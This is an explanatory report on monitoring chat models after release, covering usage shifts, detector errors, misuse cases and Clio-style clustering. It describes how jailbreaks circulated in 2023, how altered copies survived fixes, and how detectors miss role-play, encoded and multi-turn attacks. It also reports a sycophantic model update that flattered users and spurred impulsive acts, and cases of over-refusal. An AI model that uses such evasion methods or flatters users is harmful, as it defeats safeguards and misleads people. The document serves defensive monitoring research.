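# Monitoring aligned chat models after release: changing users, jailbreaks, misuse and satisfaction

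## What changes once a chat model is released

An aligned chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse certain requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. A developer trains and tests the model on a sample of requests before opening it to the public. After release, requests come from people the developer did not select. Many ask for things that were not in the sample, and a few try to get the model to do what it should refuse. Monitoring after release means noticing these changes, judging which matter, and altering the model or the protections around it.

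### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model is first trained to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has been through only this first stage. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by disjointed text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through later training stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

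Those later stages are called post-training. The first is fine-tuning on examples. People or existing models write good answers to a range of requests, and the training makes the chat model more likely to produce such answers, word by word. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert explains that imitation only shows the model a particular answer to copy, whereas feedback on whole answers also shows it which kinds to avoid. Current recipes add more reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

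Models learn to refuse through the same procedure. If the examples and scores favour an answer that declines to plan a burglary, the model learns to decline. The scores reward more than safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also considers whether answers are correct and helpful, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour and whether users like them, and the weight on each affects the result. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than a rule the software looks up, so the model may comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one (over-refusal).

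The training sample also comes from a particular period and group of users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early series of OpenAI models. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. The prompts were mostly in English and came mostly from people trying out an earlier version on OpenAI's own test page. The researchers left out customers who had already built the models into their products. They tested the result on customers whose prompts weren't used in training. This was a fair check on whether the model suited similar users in the same period, but it couldn't show whether the model would suit later users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their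 method fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, which stay the same during conversations and change only when the developer updates the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. Retraining a leading model is expensive and slow, and Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training of released models often lags months or more behind the newest attacks.

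People's use of a chat model changes between updates. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, use the term "natural prompt distribution shift" for the gap between the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data and those it receives after release. Existing users change their habits, new ones join, and people in another region ask for different things. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before.

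### Four signals that come apart

After release, a developer has four things to track, none of which can substitute for the others. User traffic is who uses the model and for what. A jailbreak is an input designed to make an aligned model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works with many different harmful requests, so people can reuse it and share it. Misuse is the use of a model for a harmful purpose, with or without a jailbreak. Satisfaction is what users think of the answers. Developers learn about it through explicit feedback, which is ratings that users give on purpose, or implicit feedback, which is signs in users' behaviour such as rephrasing a question or leaving.

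Users can jailbreak a model without misusing it. From early 2023 into 2024, a public website called JailbreakChat collected universal jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues recount that visitors uploaded candidates and members voted them up or down based on whether they worked. A user who copied a top-ranked entry to see whether it still worked, found that it did, and then closed the window had jailbroken a model without harming anyone.

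Examples of misuse without a jailbreak are just as easy to find. OpenAI (2025) banned a network of accounts, probably run from Cambodia, that wrote recruitment messages in six languages and promised high pay for trivial tasks such as liking posts on social media. The network used ChatGPT mostly for translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes other scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. Honest people writing in a second language want the same help, and training a model to refuse it would deny it to them too. A count of jailbreaks would have missed these scammers because they didn't need one.

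Users may be satisfied with a chat model that advises them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI later admitted that the small group who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it, and their approval helped persuade the company to release it. The company began withdrawing it three days after launch. Sycophancy is the term for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

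Some harmless users also set off misuse alarms. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for security firms reports losing an account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in candidates' résumés. The jobs were in offensive security, where firms pay specialists to attack their systems and find weak points. Nobody has verified the complaint, and OpenAI may have had other grounds. But a classifier could plausibly mistake such résumés for misuse, and if many such recruiters started using ChatGPT, alarms would rise without any rise in misuse.

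### When the requests no longer match the sample

Statistics has a vocabulary for these changes. Let x stand for a request and y for its label, harmful or not. The developer's sample follows a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting a given request together with a given label. Distribution shift is a difference between the requests a developer built or tested a system on and those the system now receives. *Shift Happens* (2021) puts it formally as any change in the joint distribution, which splits into factors in two ways:

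p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Here p(x) is how common each kind of request is, and p(y) gives the shares of harmful and harmless requests. p(y | x) is the chance that a request of a given kind is harmful, and p(x | y) is how common each kind is among harmful requests or among harmless ones.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definitions of three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. In prior probability shift, also called label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes, and the case that matters most here is when p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same.

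One invented example can illustrate all of these changes. A chat model receives 1,000 requests a day, and 100 of them ask it to translate a job offer. Scammers send 10 of those 100. The 900 requests for other things are all harmless.

| Situation | All requests | Job-offer translations | Harmful requests | Harmful share of all requests, p(y) | Harmful share of job-offer translations, p(y given x) |
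|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.0% | 10% |
| More recruiters (covariate shift) | 1,020 | 120 | 12 | 1.2% | 10% |
| More scammers (prior probability shift) | 1,020 | 120 | 30 | 2.9% | 25% |
| New usage policy (concept shift) | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 3.0% | 30% |

With more recruiters, 20 extra translations arrive each day, and the new senders are honest or dishonest in the same proportion as the old ones. With more scammers, the 20 extra translations all come from scammers, who write just as scammers did before. With the new usage policy, the developer forbids messages selling schemes that pay people mainly to recruit others, and 20 translations that were acceptable yesterday are now banned. The users are the same, but the chance that a job-offer translation counts as harmful triples.

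*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists sudden changes in banks' loan policies as a common cause of concept shift. Developers of chat models also change their rules. Anthropic states that it regularly updates its usage policy and detection methods in response to how people use its models.

A developer who only counts topics cannot tell the two middle rows apart. Both days have 1,020 requests, including 120 job-offer translations, but one has 12 harmful requests and the other has 30. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate covariate shift from prior probability shift. Somebody has to read and label a sample of the new requests. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds that the two types of shift can overlap unless the definition of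 covariate shift also requires a change in p(x | y).

Research on jailbreaks often ignores changes in p(y | x). Piet and colleagues assume that it stays fixed, reasoning that the label of a given prompt does not change with time. This is reasonable for jailbreaks as long as the policy stays the same, since the text usually reveals the attempt. It is much less reasonable for scams, because the same innocent-looking sentence may come from a recruiter or a scammer. In that case p(y | x) changes whenever the mix of senders changes, as in the table, where it rises from 10% to 25%.

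### Detectors and their errors

Reading everything is out of the question. The detectors in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) have to get through trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scores messages or conversations for jailbreaks or disallowed content. It flags whatever scores above a threshold, and the developer chooses that threshold from sample data, a step called calibration. Suppose that reviewers have labelled 100 conversations, and the detector then sorts them like this:

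| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. A lower threshold might catch 19 of the 20 harmful conversations but also flag 12 of the 80 harmless ones, giving a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 15%.

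Neither rate means much without the other, because a detector that flagged everything would have a TPR of 100%. Careful comparisons therefore fix one rate and compare the other. Piet and colleagues set the FPR at 1% for every detector they tried, and found that PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their own baseline missed 2.0%. The invented table makes its detector look better than it might in practice, because a fifth of the table's conversations are harmful. When harm is rare, even a low FPR can leave reviewers with mostly false alarms.

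Shifts affect the TPR and FPR differently. The security recruiters would raise the FPR, because their requests are harmless but look unlike the harmless requests in the calibration sample. An unfamiliar jailbreak lowers the TPR. More scammers of the old kind produce more flags but leave both rates unchanged. A new usage policy can lower the TPR even if the requests stay the same, because the recruiting pitches that the detector was right to ignore under the old policy now count as misses.

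Detectors are useful partly because the chat model's weights stay fixed, and a developer can retrain a small detector far more often than a large model. Detectors are only one layer among several. In a September 2026 post about its model GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, detectors that run around it, and later analysis outside the live conversation.

### From a single message to a group of accounts

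Some signals, such as a pasted jailbreak, a plain request for malware or a thumbs-down, can be detected from one message, while others require the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the example of possible violence, where a single message may look harmless but the pattern across a long exchange does not. At the account level, Anthropic uses a model to summarise single interactions and then examines the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence campaign whose individual posts look unremarkable. Anthropic also groups conversations by topic to detect shifts in user traffic, which appear only in bulk.

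The widest level of monitoring covers groups of linked accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a team of freelancers, probably in Russia, who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. In another case, someone split the building of malicious software into web-development jobs that each looked harmless. A developer who judged each message separately would have had little evidence of misuse. The drawback of wider monitoring is that the developer has to examine more of what people write, and most of it will be as innocent as the work in those eight accounts.

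Flags are handled in much the same way at every level. OpenAI says trained reviewers read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study, or ban the user along with that person's other accounts. The user may appeal, and the security recruiter complained that the rejection of his appeal looked like a form letter. Reports from users also enter OpenAI's review process.

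The findings can then lead to a better detector, a revised policy, a new system prompt or a different reward model for the next round of training. These changes take very different lengths of time. When OpenAI withdrew a flattering model update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. The rollback was fast because the earlier version already existed. A correction that needs new weights takes longer because it requires more training and another round of tests.

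## What conversation logs show about changing users

A developer that wants to know how its users are changing can start with the conversations it stores. Companies seldom publish these conversations, so outside researchers mostly work with three public logs. Later experiments on jailbreaks and detectors also use them.

### Three public logs

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and demonstrations. The chatbots gave free access to OpenAI's GPT‑3.5‑Turbo and GPT‑4. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to let the researchers publish their conversations. The log records the time of each exchange and the country and state of the user's internet address. The largest shares came from the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%).

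Zhao and colleagues expect the log to overrepresent IT workers, because they are the most likely to visit Hugging Face, and members of the Reddit forums where the link circulated. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. At least one of two detectors of toxic content (abusive, hateful or sexual text) flagged 10.46% of user messages. Most of what OpenAI's detector flagged was sexual content.

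*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, presents conversations from the team's free website, where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. The team kept people coming back by publishing a ranking of the models. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna‑13B because it was the site's default. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the site's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models and tend to open with hostile or explicit prompts. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in bulk, and they caution that the mix of topics may not match real use.

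*ToxicChat* (2023) is the smallest log and has the most careful labels. Lin, Wang and colleagues took a random sample of opening messages to the Vicuna demonstration. To save work, they treated messages as harmless if an existing detector gave them a very low score, and four of the researchers labelled the rest by hand. In a trial, that shortcut missed one toxic message out of 48. They judged 7.10% of the messages to be toxic and 1.75% to be jailbreak attempts.

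| Log | Period | Size | Models | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | GPT‑3.5‑Turbo, GPT‑4 | 53% of exchanges |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | 25 models | 78% of exchanges |
| ToxicChat | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | 10,166 opening messages | Vicuna | over 99% |

Developers cannot use any of these logs to determine how common harmful requests are on a commercial service. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, although both logs come from free, anonymous websites. The tool also caught only 11.7% of the messages that Lin and colleagues labelled toxic. Researchers studying ordinary use often remove problematic conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, leaves out the WildChat conversations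 tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling the rest.

Of the three datasets, only WildChat can show a trend, because the LMSYS-Chat-1M records have no dates and ToxicChat covers two weeks. Some of the changes in WildChat have nothing to do with users. The GPT‑4 chatbot received no traffic from July to October 2023 because the researchers had suspended it to save money. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a model update that OpenAI made on 27 June, so the replies alone don't show whether users became more polite.

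A later edition, WildChat‑4.8M, runs to July 2025 but has huge spikes in daily traffic that do not look like conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use develops over time, therefore discards all data after August 2024. This leaves little public data on current habits, so finding out who uses chat models today depends on what the developers choose to publish.

### What the developers report

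*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated pipeline sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and purpose. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. The analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

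Early users were disproportionately male, but Chatterji and colleagues report that the gap has since narrowed dramatically. Growth was faster in lower-income countries. Work messages grew steadily, but messages unrelated to work grew faster. The non-work share rose from 53%, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *How People Use ChatGPT*, to 73%, according to *How the World Actually Uses ChatGPT*, an anonymous summary for teachers.

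In nearly 80% of conversations, users sought practical guidance, information or help with writing, while relatively few conversations were about programming. These users are a much broader group than the people whose prompts were used to train InstructGPT.

Anthropic publishes a recurring study called the Anthropic Economic Index. The January 2026 edition covered a million consumer conversations and a million API requests, all from November 2025. The API lets other firms' software call the model. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that the ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of consumer use and almost a third of API traffic.

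By February 2026, consumer use had become less concentrated, with the share of the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19%, according to xskill's *Anthropic Economic Index report*, a Russian-language summary of the March edition. The average task also became slightly less valuable, measured by the hourly pay of the people who normally do it, which fell from $49.30 to $47.90. The summary attributes this to growth in everyday requests and the move of some coding to the API. Only the first is a change in what people want, but a developer that monitored only its consumer website could not have distinguished coders who moved to the API from coders who stopped using the model.

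In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with a small sample of conversations from every day, which makes short cycles visible. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply two days later. A monitor that compared that week in April with a week in May would find a large change in requests caused by the tax deadline.

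The same edition shows how much users' behaviour depends on the product. People leave more decisions to the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, than in ordinary chat or Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produce a blog post or article take 13 or more rounds, whereas the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Anthropic estimates that about two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even on the same kind of task, and the rest because the mix of tasks is different. So if many users moved from one product to another, their requests would change even if they were using the model for the same purposes.

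OpenAI's 73% and Anthropic's 35% to 50% aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT's users are more casual. Chatterji and colleagues count messages, which gives long chats more weight than short ones, while Anthropic counts conversations. Anthropic also has a separate category for coursework, whereas the ChatGPT study divides use into work and non-work and would presumably count coursework as non-work.

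### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built its usage studies on a system called Clio. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe it as a way to find patterns across millions of conversations without having people read them. Analysts do not have to decide in advance what to look for, which helps them notice uses that nobody expected.

Clio first extracts attributes from each conversation. Ordinary software counts the exchanges, and a model identifies the language and briefly summarizes what the user wanted, leaving out private details. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a social media caption for a video about why small local businesses should use video marketing, and the summary keeps the request and the subject.

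Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The procedure tries to make this sum as small as it can:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

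Here xᵢ is the embedding of summary i, and μ(i) is the centre of its group. The analyst picks k to suit the sample size, and k can be many thousands.

Next, Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description. The caption request goes into a group about writing captions for social media. Thousands of groups are too many to take in at once, so Claude also arranges them into a hierarchy. The caption group belongs to a broader one about social media content, which belongs to one about digital marketing. Analysts can browse the result as a map or a tree and colour the groups by language, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

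Clio uses several checks to protect privacy. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks that extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. The model that writes the group descriptions is instructed to omit private information, and another model deletes any group whose description still contains some. When Tamkin and colleagues followed 5,000 conversations through these stages, about 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A model also made these judgments, and it had been right on 98% of a test set of 1,237 examples.

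*WildVis* (2024) is an open tool that lets anyone search and map the public chat logs. It shows a group of requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat and a group about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Those logs cannot be released, so it repeats the analyses on WildChat, where others can check them.

### How far to trust the groups

To test Clio from end to end, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio sorted the chats into small groups without seeing the topics, then matched each group to the topic that fitted best. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The team attributes the drop partly to Claude's tendency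 to avoid such material, which also made the artificial chats worse, and partly to overlap between the topics.

This test is fairly easy because Claude wrote each chat to fit a topic and then summarised it, whereas real users switch between subjects and leave much of what they mean unsaid. The checks on real conversations are smaller but more informative. Staff read 200 conversations, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. If anything, this would make harmful use look more common than it is. A review of 5,904 group assignments found that on average 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

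These error rates are low enough for tracking common uses but too high for counting rare ones. If the method stays the same, misplaced conversations alone are unlikely to explain a change from 24% to 19% in a task's share. But if one conversation in a thousand concerns some dangerous subject and the system misplaces 1% of the others into that group, the misplaced conversations outnumber the real ones by about ten to one.

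### Coordinated abuse and detector errors

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can see the results and trace a group back to individual accounts.

In one such run, Clio identified a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that one operation was running them automatically, and removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play. Staff used a third group to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues add that several of these operations varied their text enough to escape a search for matching strings, but Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings.

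Anthropic also used Clio when it expected new kinds of trouble. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations in which Claude did so and used the results to refine its safeguards. Before the American elections that year, it had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting and used Clio to group them. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy forbids.

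The most useful application for a monitor may be checking existing detectors. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they then compared the average rating with the share that Anthropic's detectors had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with many flags but low ratings suggested false positives, and groups with few flags but high ratings suggested misses.

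The false positives included résumés and job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. The team suspects that résumés set off the detectors because they are full of personal details, which also appear in attempts to track or target someone. This makes the complaint of the security recruiter who lost his OpenAI account over candidates' résumés more believable, although OpenAI uses different detectors from Anthropic. The detectors also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused the requests that the detectors missed.

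This comparison treats Claude's rating as the truth. On the 200 conversations that staff also rated, Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with theirs, which is good but leaves room for shared mistakes. If Claude and a detector both classify a harmful kind of request as harmless, the group gets a low rating and few flags, and only a person reading random conversations would notice the mistake.

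### What aggregate analysis misses

Minimum group sizes protect individuals and small organisations, but they also remove the rare conversations that a safety team may care about most. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse" and cannot prove that some behaviour is absent. They reply that safety runs drop the minimum and that Anthropic has other detectors for single conversations. These measures solve only part of the problem, because k-means puts every conversation into some group, however poorly it fits. One person's request for help with a poison may be grouped with thousands of chemistry students' questions, under a title that describes the students' questions.

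Acting on a model's labels raises a similar worry. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone; staff reviewed the suspicious ones first. That protects users if a group is mislabelled, but it doesn't correct errors in published statistics, which count the model's labels without review.

Changes in the categories themselves are harder to spot. Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of English conversations in WildChat and found that 6.7% were about coding. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and other logs and put coding at 15% to 25% in each. If one company had reported these two results in successive years, interest in coding would have appeared to more than double. Language counts also vary with the method. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues, who use different software and ignore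 languages with few prompts, count 65 in the same log.

The Economic Index has changed in this way. Clio did not support analysis by geography in 2024, but Anthropic added geographic analysis for Claude.ai in a later report, along with a study of how businesses use the API. In June 2026 it changed the sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produces. Anthropic justifies the changes by saying that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use its models. This is fair, since a fixed method would have missed the growth of Claude Code. However, a difference between editions may now come from the change in method. To correct for this, analysts can label one old sample with both the old and the new categories and subtract any difference between the two results.

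The sampling method also matters. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and kept one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to be selected. For others, they sampled conversations directly. Switching methods would make topics that people discuss at length seem to become more or less common.

Business traffic is the largest gap in the published data. The Clio paper's published results cover only the free and individual paid versions of Claude.ai, and the ChatGPT study covers only the consumer product. Tamkin and colleagues explain that they were studying how individuals use Claude, and that safety investigations also cover some API traffic. Anthropic excludes some customers, such as trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. The Economic Index now includes API traffic, which Anthropic says comes mostly from businesses.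 This helps track the coders who left the website, but an analyst still needs to examine the consumer and API figures together to see where they went.

### Traffic measures that logs can support

The most basic measure is the share of conversations devoted to each task, broken down by country, language and product. To interpret a change in it, a developer needs to know whether new people have arrived or existing users have changed their habits. Let S be the share of all conversations that concern work. If w_g is the fraction of conversations that come from user group g, and s_g is the share of that group's conversations that concern work, then S = Σ w_g s_g. With a prime for the later period, the change in S splits into two parts:

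S′ − S = Σ (w′_g − w_g) s_g + Σ w′_g (s′_g − s_g)

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of users, and the second is the effect of changed habits within the groups. xskill reports that people who have used Claude for at least six months use it for work 7 percentage points more often than others. Suppose work accounts for 50% of conversations among experienced users and 43% among newcomers, and newcomers grow from 20% to 50% of traffic. The overall share of work then falls from 48.6% to 46.5%, even though nobody has changed their habits. Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work* suggests that a similar shift is under way, since it describes Anthropic's early adopters as highly technical and its newest users as bringing lower-wage tasks.

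When new users arrive, developers need new test questions based on what those users ask, because the model may answer those questions less well. A change in experienced users' habits may instead be due to a new feature, or to the model getting better or worse at a task.

| Measure | What a change may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each task, by country, language and product | Different users or different habits | New categories, a holiday or deadline, a move to another product |
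| The same shares among accounts of equal age | Changed habits | Dissatisfied users leaving and the rest staying |
| Growth of each group of similar conversations | A new use | Scripts, or an algorithm that has redrawn the groups |
| Number of accounts sending near-identical requests | Coordinated abuse | A popular template, such as one for image prompts |
| Rates of flags and refusals within each group | Missed harm or over-refusal | An update to the model, the detector or the policy |

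It is hard to compare accounts of equal age without a reliable way to recognise returning users. Developers have account records, but public logs identify users only by a coded IP address, which everyone in an office may share and which may change mid-conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses an edition of WildChat that, after cleaning, has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. It links conversations that share a coded address, country and state, but these may still come from different users, so it treats its user-level WildChat results with caution.

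## How jailbreaks appear, spread and fade

A company's logs show a jailbreak only after someone has tried it on the company's model. Users share many jailbreaks before then, on forums and websites that outsiders can monitor without access to any company's data.

### The public trade in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of the trade in jailbreak prompts, but it is now several years old. The researchers built a system called JailbreakHub and used it to collect 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way, though a tag shows only what the poster hoped a prompt would do. Three people labelled a random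 sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. A core of 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The busiest posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon moved on from GPT‑3.5 to GPT‑4 and Google's Bard. Following only this core would miss most jailbreaks, because it contributed about 250, less than a fifth of the total.

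Shen and colleagues sorted jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording to see how long they lasted. About nine in ten groups were small, with fewer than nine jailbreaks each. On average, two accounts shared a small group's jailbreaks over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared a larger group's over 208 days. The researchers suggest that users spread the jailbreaks that work and that the others soon disappear.

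This is only partly convincing, because the time between the first and last post tends to grow with the number of posts, so large groups would look longer-lived even if their jailbreaks were no better. When the team tested jailbreaks on GPT‑3.5, those from the small groups succeeded 64% of the time and those from the 11 largest groups 69%. Jailbreaks that succeeded more than 95% of the time made up 27% of those in the large groups and 12% of those in the small ones. A developer that tested only popular jailbreaks would therefore have missed many that worked.

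The figures of 42 and 208 days also measure how long people posted jailbreaks rather than how long they used them. People can keep using a jailbreak they have saved, and jailbreaks can stay on a website long after they stop working. Some groups were still active when data collection ended, so they lasted longer than recorded.

New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. The oldest large group of jailbreaks, a form of role-play, started on Reddit on 8 January 2023, reached other forums and Discord a month later, and had stopped spreading by the end of October. Another group started on Discord, where users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. It took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, so anyone watching only the public forums would have learned of it more than three months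 late.

The main source of jailbreaks also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September the websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues noticed that users had begun to package jailbreaks with models and offer them as a service. Two of the three websites contributed nothing after June, so the shift was towards one site, FlowGPT. The team had found its Discord servers through a public directory, so some users may instead have moved to servers it couldn't see.

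### What happened when the model changed

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the jailbreaks still worked after updates. They had GPT‑4 generate 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's rules restricted, checked the questions by hand, and put them to three versions of GPT‑3.5, with and without a jailbreak. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question.

| GPT‑3.5 version | No jailbreak | Largest groups, average | Largest groups, best | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best |
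|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The first column is high because the categories include legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model usually helps with even without a jailbreak. The effect of a jailbreak depended heavily on the kind of harm, which an average over all 13 categories does not show. In March, jailbreaks from the largest groups raised the success rate for fraud from 0.7% to 63.2%, but lowered it for political lobbying from 96.7% to 89.6%.

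The June update made almost no difference, but the November version stopped most known jailbreaks. The model was then less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly. It also refused to do simple arithmetic when the request included a blocked jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, and the arithmetic refusals suggest that it reacted to the jailbreak rather than to the question.

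The fix was less complete than it appears from the averages. Three jailbreaks from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Altered copies of jailbreaks from the largest groups succeeded 27% to 39% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for the originals. A developer that retested only the exact texts it already knew would have overestimated how well the fix worked.

### What circulates now

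There seems to be no comparable count of circulating jailbreaks for 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 lifespans may no longer hold. The more recent evidence comes from safeguard testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since late 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes some recent systems that were vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks and others that took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Public forums are therefore still worth monitoring for the first kind of system, but they probably reveal much less about the second.

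Jailbreak techniques fall into a few broad families, and each requires something different from a monitor. Role-play is hard to separate from innocent use because, as Shen and colleagues found, most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character. A detector that flags role-play will annoy people who write fiction or play games. To catch translated or encoded requests, a detector must be able to read everything that the chat model can. When someone spreads a request over several turns, the monitor has to score the whole conversation.

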